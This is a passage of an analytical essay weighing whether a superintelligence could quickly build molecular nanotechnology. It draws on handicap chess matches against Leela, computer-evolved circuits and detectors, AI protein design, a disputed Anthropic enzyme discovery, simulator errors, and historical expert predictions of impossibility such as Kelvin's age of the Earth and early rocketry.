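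The physicist Ted Sanders used chess to argue more broadly that "superintelligence is not omnipotence" in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, where "ANI" means an AI that is good at one narrow task. The piece is an excerpt from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player who is 400 points ahead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. Sanders put AlphaZero at about 3500 and a pawn at about 200 points, and concluded that AlphaZero would play at only about 1500 without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2500 would expect to score more than 99 percent of the points against it.

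Sanders took the value of a pawn from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has since helped to test the idea. Kaufman runs versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, that start games with pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives an early version playing without its queen a rating of about 1800 in fairly fast games on the website Lichess, where ratings run higher than official ones. The bots have since improved a great deal. By December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a human needed nearly the strength of an international master (the title below grandmaster, usually rated at least 2400) to break even in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes.

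Even the best human players struggle at this speed. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, lost 14–2 when the program started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Without its queen, it drew a match with him in bullet, which is faster still. In a public challenge in March 2026, the program gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that it scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games against strong players. The organizers then allowed an extra second per move, and titled players played more than 400 games under the new limit. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20–14.

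Humans do much better with time to think. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, then 60, had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move, and beat the program 4.5–3.5 when it started without a knight, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. In Jerusalem in November 2025, the program started without a rook and each player had 90 minutes. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. Kaufman estimates that at this speed a player rated about 2400 would break even with the program when it starts without a rook, and one rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight.

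Sanders's figure of 1500 is therefore several hundred points too low for blitz, but it may be about right for long games. Kaufman values the missing knight at three pawns, the rook at about four and the queen at about eight. By his estimates, the break-even rating is 200 points lower for a missing rook than for a missing knight, a difference of about one pawn. At the same rate, it would be about 1600 for a missing queen. That calculation rests on only two estimates, but they are consistent with Sanders's main point that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of skill to overcome, as when a player has only a king and can't win.

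The matches also show that the handicap a program can overcome depends on how long its opponents have to think. With a rook missing, Leela performed at a rating of about 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, but at only 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem. Some of that gap of nearly 600 points may come from the different opponents, since many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably underrated, but most of it comes from the extra time the humans had to think.

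Training for the handicap matters too. An ordinary version of Leela lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024 when it started without a knight, while a version adapted for such games later beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, by 9.5–4.5. *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an earlier post by titotal, the critic of diamondoid nanotechnology, offers a possible explanation. titotal, then rated about 1100, describes needing about 20 games to draw with a handicapped Stockfish and about 30 more to beat it. The post suggests that a grandmaster might do better than the engine in such games, because a grandmaster could choose traps that a weak player would find difficult.

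These results measure how large a disadvantage a program can overcome against a particular kind of opponent with a particular amount of time. None of those quantities has a counterpart in nanotechnology. Nobody can measure the disadvantage of a designer that starts with only protein in warm water and wants to build a diamond factory. Neither Nakamura's defeats nor Benjamin's victory is therefore evidence about whether a superintelligence could build one.

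### An opponent and inert matter

A player missing a queen will lose against perfect play. Leela wins such games because people make mistakes, and it steers toward complicated positions where they make more. Kaufman found that nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97 percent, measured by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. Engineering has no opponent, so a designer cannot rely on mistakes to overcome an obstacle such as a carbon atom that bonds more strongly to the tool than to the workpiece.

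The lack of an opponent also makes some things easier. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes the mathematician asking whether the disorder that scientists struggle against is a force opposed to order or only the absence of order. He called the first a Manichaean devil, which would change its plans to frustrate the scientist, as a chess opponent does, and the second an Augustinian devil, which is merely difficult. Nature is the second kind. Atoms do not move in order to spoil a design, whereas two knights fail to force mate only because the defender keeps moving the king away.

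Wiener also compared chess with mathematics, in a passage quoted by the history of mathematics site MacTutor. He wrote that a single lapse of attention can lose a chess game, but a mathematician can erase errors, so only their best moments count. This helps the defenders, because a designer can also discard any number of bad drawings. But the designer must be able to tell which drawing is good before building it.

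In chess, that kind of checking takes very little time. The rules are complete and exact, so every game a program plays against itself gives it correct information about chess. By June 2024, according to VnExpress, Leela had played more than 2.5 billion such games. A designer of nanomachines has no test that is as fast and reliable. If a chemist could test a new reaction every minute, one after another, 2.5 billion tests would take about 4,750 years.

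A chess program also has the exact position of every piece, whereas in many physical systems small measurement errors grow until predictions are useless. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round bumpers. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce, so a mind that measured it five times more precisely could predict only one more bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the size of the bumpers, and nobody can predict the ball's path any further.

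The pinball example shows that intelligence is not always enough to predict a physical system, but engineers can often avoid this limit by choosing designs that do not multiply small errors. A stiff arm, for instance, returns to nearly the same place after each small disturbance.

### Simple games and rich domains

Sanders used AlphaZero to argue that even superhuman play is less strange than people expect. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that humans had played for centuries, and experts can usually explain why its moves are reasonable. It also found no shortcut to victory. Sanders expects a superintelligence asked to design a fusion power plant to behave similarly, starting from known ways of confining the fuel, running imperfect simulations and then planning experiments to improve the design.

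Yudkowsky objected, in a comment on Sanders's excerpt, that chess is too simple to support this. A superintelligence could not beat a short program at noughts and crosses, because the program can already play perfectly. At the other extreme, he wrote, Russia today could easily defeat the whole world of the eleventh century. He thinks the weaker side's disadvantage grows as a domain becomes more complicated and less well understood, and that chess is much closer to noughts and crosses than to war. Arbital makes a similar exception for any domain so simple and closed that people already know the best play.

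Go, which has far more possible positions than chess, gives him some support. Another commenter points out that Go programs now play openings that experts once considered bad, such as an early invasion of the corner, and that human players have copied them. The commenter also notes that humans can still beat the best Go programs with a large enough handicap. Humans have also won without a handicap, by imitating a program that researchers had trained to exploit the weaknesses of a top Go program.

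But intelligence may not always count for more in a more complicated domain. One respondent to Yudkowsky says its benefits might run out sooner there. The respondent also points out that modern Russia would bring its factories, fuel and weapons, and asks how 200 people with only modern knowledge would do against the eleventh century. That comparison is closer to the bootstrap scenario, in which the AI has excellent knowledge but has to work through other people's laboratories. The 200 people would still have a large advantage, but they could not build a tank in a week.

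Sanders's evidence from AlphaZero has another weakness. People had studied chess intensively for centuries before any computer played it, so it isn't surprising that they had already found most of the good openings. Very few people have worked on designing molecular machines in hard materials, and for a much shorter time, so they are more likely to have missed important ideas, although this doesn't show that those ideas lead to a working replicator.

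A commenter on the same post says that AlphaZero found no way to "hack" chess because none exists, but that the real world does have such hacks, since life is built from nanotechnology. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be limited to ordinary factories. But it is little evidence that dry diamond machines are feasible, because they are very unlike cells.

How rich a domain is also depends on the task. If a superintelligence only had to gain power by any means, it could look for weaknesses in computers, institutions and people as well as in chemistry, and it would be rash to rule them all out. Few of those weaknesses would help it build a diamondoid replicator within a week.

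### Surprising moves and exhaustive endgames

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, has asked what kind of difficulty real design problems present. Their solutions might resemble the program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which expert commentators did not expect but players could make sense of afterwards. Or they might resemble the longest wins in a chess tablebase, some of which have no explanation that a human can follow, and perhaps none at all beyond the fact that the computer checked every alternative.

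If nanotechnology is like the Go move, a better designer could recognize a good solution that humans had overlooked. If it is like the tablebase, intelligence helps much less, because only an exhaustive search would find the solution, and the space of designs is far too big for one. Seven-piece tablebases cover about 4 × 10^14 positions, while even a short protein has 10^130 possible sequences. As Manheim points out, the design space for nanomachines of arbitrary shape is bigger still.

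Manheim doesn't claim to know the answer, but he mentions a reason for some optimism about such searches. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a large number of cities, yet real travelling salesmen easily find routes that are short enough. A designer also needs only a machine that works, not the best one possible. But almost any route will get the salesman home eventually, whereas a replicator missing one step may not copy itself at all. Finding a working replicator could be more like opening a combination lock, where nearly every attempt fails and a near miss gives no clue.

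For proteins, the evidence favours the more hopeful model. Evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of possible sequences but has still found a great many that work, so useful proteins cannot be so rare or so randomly scattered that only an exhaustive search would find them. Proteins also tolerate small changes, so a search can move from one working sequence to another in small steps. There is no such evidence for machines made of hard materials, which probably tolerate small changes less well, so a designer would have to rely much more on calculation.

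Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, consider the objection that humans trying to foresee a superintelligence's actions are like beginners trying to predict a grandmaster's play. They suggest starting instead with AIs that are only as good as the best human experts, but extremely numerous, and working out in detail what they could build. If a billion such AIs could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. This would be a real lower bound on what smarter AIs could build, because it would rest on a worked-out route rather than on the designer's general superiority.

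A negative answer would be less conclusive. Even if a billion expert-level AIs would probably fail, a superintelligence might succeed, just as Thompson's computer found wins that generations of experts had missed. The analysis would still show which step had stopped the AIs. A better designer might well get past that step if they were short of ideas, but greater intelligence would probably help much less if they were waiting for experiments.

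## Designs that computers found and experts had missed

Computers have searched for designs in electronics, optics and biology, and have found some that experts had missed. These searches are better evidence about nanotechnology than chess engines are, because a circuit or a protein has to work in the physical world. None of the results below overturned an accepted law, and in most cases no expert had called the design impossible.

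### An evolved circuit

The clearest case of experts doubting a design that then worked comes from electronics. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes using artificial evolution to find a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The task is easy with a clock or a timing component, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit had only 100 logic cells in one corner of a reprogrammable chip. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts up to a millisecond. Thompson writes that "many people thought this would not be possible".

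A string of 1,800 bits set the wiring and function of the cells. The program started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip and measured how differently the circuit responded to the two tones. It then bred the next 50 strings mainly from the better ones, with a few random changes in each. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, at about five seconds a test.

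To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed the outputs of its cells at constant values and watched for any effect. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

Both effects are ordinary physics. Designers of digital circuits follow rules that keep such effects small, so that they can treat each cell as a simple switch. Thompson does not record the doubters' reasons, but they were probably thinking of circuits that follow these rules. If so, their objection applied only to such circuits, and a search that ignored the rules avoided it.

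The circuit was also fragile. It worked perfectly only within the 10 °C range in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved the best version to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, although another circuit from the same population worked almost perfectly there.

The program tested only about 250,000 of the about 10^542 possible strings of 1,800 bits. It succeeded because slightly better circuits got slightly better scores. Earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed. Nobody knows whether a search for replicators would have similar guidance, or whether failed designs would give no sign of which were closer to working.

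### An evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a later attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors and without the capacitor that normally sets the timing. Ten of the 20 runs reached the target frequency to within 1 percent. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, by doing something nobody had asked for. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The scoring rule rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, because the search never got started without that reward.

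Some of the real oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. When the researchers simulated the circuits, including all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

A designer who trusted that simulation would have rejected circuits that worked. Both experiments support the defenders' claim that experts overlook workable designs, but they also support the critics' claim that a designer needs a laboratory, because the computer found these circuits by testing real hardware thousands of times. If each of Thompson's 5,000 generations had taken a day, as a round of chemistry experiments easily could, his run would have lasted nearly 14 years, even with all 50 circuits tested at once. A superintelligence would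 not have to rely on random changes, so it should need far fewer rounds, but neither experiment shows how many fewer.

### Experiments designed by computer

Where scientists know the physics well enough, a search can run entirely in simulation. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) looked for better ways to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. Existing detectors such as LIGO split a laser beam, send it down two arms several kilometres long and compare the light that returns. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million layouts, and people have studied very few of them.

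Instead of testing the layouts one by one, the researchers simulated a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that can imitate many layouts. Setting a mirror to let all the light through, for example, removes it from the design. A grid of three by three cells has up to 187 adjustable numbers, which a program can improve a little at a time. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the program had found 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for each task. (Their own breakdown by task adds up to 59.)

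The largest gain was for signals from neutron stars that have just merged. The best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive to these signals as the tuned Voyager, so it could detect the same event 4.1 times as far away. Because volume grows as the cube of distance, it would detect nearly 70 times as many events.

Most of the designs the researchers examined give each arm its own laser instead of splitting one beam. No expert had said that this could not work, and the researchers could explain afterwards why it did. In Manheim's terms, the designs are more like AlphaGo's surprising move than a tablebase win that nobody can explain. But they exist only in simulation, and the simulator contains only accepted physics, so the search could not have overturned a physical law.

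Physicists have built at least one design from another of Krenn's programs, PyTheus. It produces entanglement, a quantum link between particles that makes their measured properties match in ways no ordinary shared cause can explain. To entangle two photons that have never interacted, physicists usually start with two entangled pairs and make a joint measurement on one photon from each. PyTheus found a simpler design that needs neither the entangled pairs nor the joint measurement. Krenn at first thought it must be wrong, but a team led by Xiao-Song Ma in Nanjing built it and reported in 2024 that it worked. The theory Krenn already used was right. The design relies on a quantum effect that physicists had known about since the 1990s, which occurs when nothing reveals which of several sources a photon came from.

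### Proteins and enzymes

Protein design is the most relevant field to the bootstrap scenario, which begins with it. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test in which the company's Claude models designed binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target molecule. Designing a binder is an early step in making many drugs, and has usually taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Claude's designs succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Depending on the setup, 22 to 35 percent of the individual designs bound, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic calls typical.

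If each design succeeds or fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A laboratory needs 19 to 29 designs for a 95 percent chance of at least one binder at the usual success rates, and 7 to 13 at Claude's. These are the company's own figures, and designs for one target often fail for the same reason, so the true numbers are probably higher. Still, a laboratory can make that many proteins in one order.

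Designing an enzyme is harder because the enzyme must also speed up a reaction, which requires the right atoms in the right places at every step. In 2025 Anna Lauko, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington reported computer-designed enzymes that split a common type of chemical bond. The best was about as efficient as a typical natural enzyme, though on a test molecule that splits unusually easily. Earlier computer-designed enzymes of this type had performed much worse.

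These results make the first stage of Yudkowsky's scenario much more believable than it was in 2008. But even in Anthropic's best setup, about two designs in three failed, and each had only one job. If a first-stage machine needs 20 new proteins and a designer has a 35 percent chance of getting each one right, the chance that all 20 work in the first batch is less than one in a billion. Ordering 13 versions of each protein raises the chance to about 93 percent, if the versions fail independently and the laboratory can test each protein separately. But nobody has shown that designers can achieve a 35 percent success rate for proteins that must work together as a machine.

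### A disputed discovery

A month later, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) made the bolder claim that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. The system Claude found involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, in viruses that infect bacteria.

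Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in about 21 hours, narrowing them to some 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One copy noticed evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one enzyme. According to Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), each repeat is about 200 DNA letters long, and the virus makes large amounts of RNA from the repeats during an infection. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic claimed to have discovered the arrangement around it. The company does not yet know what the system does.

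Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives his account. Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. His group had not published its findings, but he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the system. The group had noticed the repeats more than a year before the announcement, partly by analysing public data from a 2022 experiment, the same data Claude later used.

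Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre told CNN, in a report Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he could not show the company had taken his work. He thought it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than the word "autonomous" suggests. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times, in an article the Irish Times reprinted, that many people in the field already knew about these systems.

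Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how independent the discovery was. Even Anthropic's account is weak evidence about feasibility judgments, because no expert had said that such a system could not exist, and Claude was looking for something that evolution had already made. If the company is right, an AI can do in a day an analysis that the company estimates takes an experienced scientist weeks or months. Finding out what the system does still requires experiments, and Yuval Elani, a biochemist at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks involved.

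### Why mathematics is an easier test

In mathematics, an AI system can refute a published claim without a laboratory. In 2021 the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner trained a neural network to look for counterexamples to conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. One conjecture, which had been in print for about a decade, said that every connected graph with *n* points (three or more) satisfies

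λ + μ ≥ √(*n* − 1) + 1

Here μ is the largest number of links, no two of which share a point, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table showing which points are linked. This means λ is the largest number for which the points can be given values, not all zero, so that the values of each point's neighbours add up to λ times that point's own value.

A graph with 19 points breaks the rule. Take two hubs, link each to eight points of its own, and link both to one shared point. Every link touches a hub, so μ is 2. If each hub has the value 1, each of its own points has the value 1/λ and the shared point has 2/λ. The values around a hub must add up to λ, so

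λ = 8/λ + 2/λ

and λ is √10, or about 3.16. The left side of the conjecture is then 5.16, while the right side is √18 + 1, or 5.24. Anyone who can follow this knows that the conjecture is false, however the graph was found.

A more recent example is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or tables of numbers. Volker Strassen published a method in 1969 that does this with 49 multiplications and can also handle larger matrices by splitting them into blocks. For 56 years nobody found a method of this kind that used fewer multiplications and worked for ordinary or complex numbers. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48, for complex numbers. No one had proved that 49 was the minimum, so the result contradicted no theorem. A computer can check the new method in a fraction of a second by confirming that 4,096 sums are correct.

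Such checks let a program try millions of ideas and keep only those that work. They also let people test whether a result is true regardless of who deserves the credit. The Irish Times reports that when OpenAI researchers claimed to have solved a long-standing mathematical problem in 2026, a leading mathematician said he had been using the company's AI to work towards a solution. Other mathematicians can still check the proof line by line. For a mechanosynthetic tool, the equivalent of those 4,096 sums would be an experiment on a clean surface with an undamaged tip, which Moriarty's team could not arrange in ten months.

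### When the simulator is wrong

A designer who cannot test each idea in the real world has to rely on a simulator, and a search tends to pick designs that the simulator overrates. Suppose a design's simulated score is its true quality plus an error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, error then accounts for half of the winning design's lead over an ordinary one. With a million candidates, the winner would score about 6.9 units above average (one unit is the standard deviation of true quality), but its true quality would be only about 3.4 units above average. The search still helps a great deal, but the winning design is much worse than it looks. If the simulator occasionally makes very large errors, nearly all the top candidates may owe their rank to those errors.

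Krenn and colleagues met a mild form of this problem. When they calculated a detector's sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program often produced "pathological solutions", presumably designs that did well at those frequencies and badly between them. They could fix this by calculating at 100 frequencies, because they knew the correct physics.

Robot builders have found such errors only when they tried the real machine. In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey, at the University of Sussex, evolved control programs for a small wheeled robot in simulation. Programs that evolved without the random errors of real sensors and motors did much worse on the real robot, because they depended on precision that the robot lacked. Adding realistic noise to the simulation largely solved the problem, but the researchers had to measure the robot to know how much noise to add.

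In chemistry, the best-known disputes concern new materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME program had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The same year, researchers in Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory, guided partly by such predictions, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials.

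Critics found that the laboratory's software had often misread the X-ray measurements. They also thought that about two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones in which different metal atoms share the same sites at random. The predictions had assumed that each kind of atom occupies its own sites. The Berkeley team defended its work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. But if the critics are right, the calculations left out a common feature of real crystals, and the automatic check failed to detect the mistake.

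A superintelligence would know about this mistake, would probably make fewer like it, and could ask for tests that would reveal others. But until someone ran those tests, searching more designs would also turn up more of the simulator's errors.

### Forecasts of AI are not verdicts on chemistry

Experts have a poor record of predicting AI itself. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put the chance at 8.6 percent, and forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

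*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

These forecasting mistakes are good reason to distrust anyone who says superintelligence is certainly far away, but they are not evidence that chemists are wrong about molecules. The pace of AI depends on investment, computing power and new training methods, all of which have changed quickly. Whether a carbon atom comes off a tool depends on the strength of two bonds, which AI progress doesn't change. The forecasters and the chemists are also mostly different people, with different evidence.

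Some objections to the bootstrap scenario include a forecast about AI, and such forecasts have a poor record. A critic who says that molecular calculations will remain too slow or too crude is predicting how good computer methods will become. The old doubt about protein folding was a prediction of this kind, and AlphaFold 2 showed how quickly one can fail. titotal's guess that nanofactories are at least 60 years away also depends on the pace of research, which capable AI could change. Smalley's claim that precise chemistry needs a liquid includes no forecast about AI, so AI's Olympiad medals give no reason to doubt it.

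## How past expert verdicts of impossibility turned out

Arthur C. Clarke, the British science fiction writer and early promoter of space travel, proposed his first law in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book on the limits of technology. According to the law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong. Arsov's *Quotes* (2025) reprints long extracts from the two chapters that defend it.

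Yudkowsky and Soares quote the law in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They concede that sceptics have often been right that a technology was further off than enthusiasts believed, but say that sceptics have tended to be wrong when they said "never". The concession casts some doubt on the bootstrap scenario's one-week timetable, although past delays were those of human researchers.

Clarke sorts the mistakes into failures of nerve, where the expert had all the relevant facts but would not accept what they implied, and failures of imagination, where a vital fact was still undiscovered. But nobody can tell whether an expert lacked nerve until the outcome is known. Asking what each verdict assumed is more useful, because a reader could have checked that at the time.

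### Rockets to the Moon

In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who had once taught the physicist Ernest Rutherford, argued that "shooting at the moon" was basically impossible. A projectile must reach about 7 miles a second to escape the Earth. At that speed, one gram has an energy of

½ × 0.001 kg × (11,265 m/s)² ≈ 63,500 joules ≈ 15,200 calories

Bickerton calculated that a gram of material needs 15,180 calories to escape Earth's gravity. Nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500 calories per gram, so he concluded that it had only a tenth of the energy needed, even with nothing to carry.

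Bickerton's arithmetic is right. Clarke points out that kerosene and liquid oxygen hold more energy than nitroglycerine, but they still release only about 2,300 calories per gram. No chemical fuel can lift all of itself away from the Earth, but Bickerton wrongly assumed that it has to. A rocket burns most of its fuel near the ground and leaves the exhaust behind, so many grams of fuel can give their energy to one gram of payload.

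If the exhaust leaves at speed *u* and the rocket's mass falls from *m*_0 to *m*_1, the rocket gains a speed of

*v* = *u* ln(*m*_0/*m*_1)

Kerosene and oxygen give an exhaust speed of roughly 3 kilometres a second. Reaching escape speed then takes a launch mass about 42 times the final mass, before any allowance for gravity and air resistance. The factor of 42 comes from the rocket equation, which the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published in 1903. Time's *Interplanetary Travel* reports a calculation that a 100-ton spaceship would need nearly 8,000 tons of petrol and liquid oxygen. Those are large rockets, but no physical law rules them out.

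In 1941 J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer, calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at launch to bring one pound back from the Moon, a ratio of about two billion to one. Apollo 11's rocket weighed about 2,900 tons at launch, and the capsule that came back weighed about five tons, a ratio of roughly 600 to one. Campbell understood how rockets work, but his estimate was too high by a factor of millions. Clarke says in his book that Campbell's mathematics was impeccable, but that he chose a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would use most of its fuel fighting gravity.

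A slow climb uses extra fuel because gravity takes away about 9.8 metres per second of speed for every second the engine runs. A rocket climbing straight up with a net acceleration of half that uses two-thirds of its thrust to hold itself up, so it needs enough fuel for three times the speed it gains. In the equation above, tripling the speed cubes the mass ratio. Cubing Apollo's ratio of 600 gives 216 million, so a few poor choices about the flight are enough to produce a figure like Campbell's.

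Others had already come much closer. *Just Moonshine*, a newspaper report from 1938, describes a British plan for a 5,000-ton ship with a 20-ton cabin. The ship would burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen in three successive charges of 4,000, 400 and 60 tons. The ratio of ship weight to cabin weight, 250 to one, was somewhat optimistic but within a factor of three of Apollo's.

T. O'Conor Sloane, who edited the science fiction magazine *Amazing Stories*, worried about the opposite problem, that the acceleration would crush the pilot. According to Carter's *Rockets to the Moon*, test flights and centrifuge experiments settled this only in the late 1950s. At three times the acceleration of gravity, which a trained person lying down can tolerate, a rocket reaches escape speed in a little over six minutes. A designer could therefore choose an acceleration higher than Campbell assumed and lower than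 Sloane feared.

Some critics also misapplied the physics. Carter recounts how the *New York Times* mocked the American rocket engineer Robert Goddard, claiming that a rocket in a vacuum has nothing "against which to react". In fact, a rocket pushes against its own exhaust. Goddard fired a revolver in a vacuum to show that it still recoiled, and answered other popular mistakes in *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (1921). The newspaper had appealed to Newton's third law, so a verdict of impossibility can cite a well-tested law and still be wrong because the critic misapplied it.

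Clarke is less fair to Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research. Bush told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was impossible "for many years". Clarke treats this as part of the greatest failure of nerve in history, but Bush was roughly right about the time, since the Soviet Union first flew a missile with that range nearly twelve years later, in August 1957. Bush was wrong to advise the public to leave such rockets out of its thinking.

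### Flying machines and electric lamps

Around the time of the Wright brothers' first flight in December 1903, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that "no possible combination" of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for long flights. He thought the proof was as complete as any in physics, though he allowed that a wholly new discovery might make one possible.

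Newcomb presented this as a general objection, but his reasons concerned particular machines. He argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. He also asked how a flyer could stop, since a machine that depends on speed to stay up would fall when it slowed down.

The first argument assumes that a large machine is an exact scaled-up copy of a small one and flies at the same speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine with doubled dimensions needs to fly only about 41 percent faster. Each square metre of a jumbo jet's wing carries about a hundred times as much weight as the Wrights' wing did. The second argument assumes that an aircraft must stop before it reaches the ground, but it can land while moving and stop afterwards. When Newcomb heard of the Wrights' success, he replied, according to Arsov's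 extracts, that such a machine could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot, but the Wrights took up a passenger in 1908.

William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, made a similar mistake when he dismissed Thomas Edison's plan to divide a current among many household electric lamps. Engineers of the time were used to low-resistance lamps, which draw so much current that the wires would have had to be impractically thick. Edison used high-resistance filaments. At the same power, a lamp with a hundred times the resistance draws a tenth of the current, and the wires lose a hundredth as much heat.

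### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Other verdicts failed because the expert didn't know something relevant about the world. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the flow of heat from the ground to estimate how long ago the Earth was molten. He concluded that the Earth could not be nearly as old as many geologists' theories required.

Suppose that a solid body starts at one temperature throughout, and its surface is then suddenly cooler by *T*_0. If heat moves only by conduction, the temperature below the surface rises less and less steeply with depth as the body ages. The age is

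*t* = *T*_0² / (π*κG*²)

where *G* is the rise in temperature per metre of depth and *κ* measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin's values were roughly 3,900 °C for *T*_0, 0.036 °C per metre for *G* and 37 square metres a year for *κ*. They give about 100 million years, close to his own figure of 98 million. He allowed a range of 20 to 400 million and later narrowed it to between 20 and 40 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

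Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was too low mainly because he treated the interior as rigid. Hot rock deep in the Earth flows slowly and carries heat upwards, so the temperature below the surface keeps rising steeply with depth for far longer than it would in a rigid Earth. John Perry, Kelvin's former assistant, pointed out in 1895 that better heat transport in the interior could stretch the age to billions of years. The usual explanation for Kelvin's error is that he did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, but Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter (2007) argue in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* that adding this heat to his model would not have changed the answer much.

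The law of heat conduction that Kelvin applied to the Earth is still correct, but the Earth does not behave as he assumed. A chemist could make the same kind of mistake about a machine nobody has built. The chemist is much less likely to lack a basic law, since physicists have known the equation for the electrons in molecules for a century.

In Clarke's own examples of missing knowledge, the experts lacked facts that nobody had yet discovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. Within decades, astronomers were determining this from starlight. Rutherford ridiculed the idea of useful power from atoms because splitting them took more energy than it released. He died in 1937, before anyone discovered that a uranium nucleus can split and release neutrons that split others. The first chain reaction followed in 1942. Both men also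 assumed that the methods available to them were the only ones possible.

### Verdicts that held

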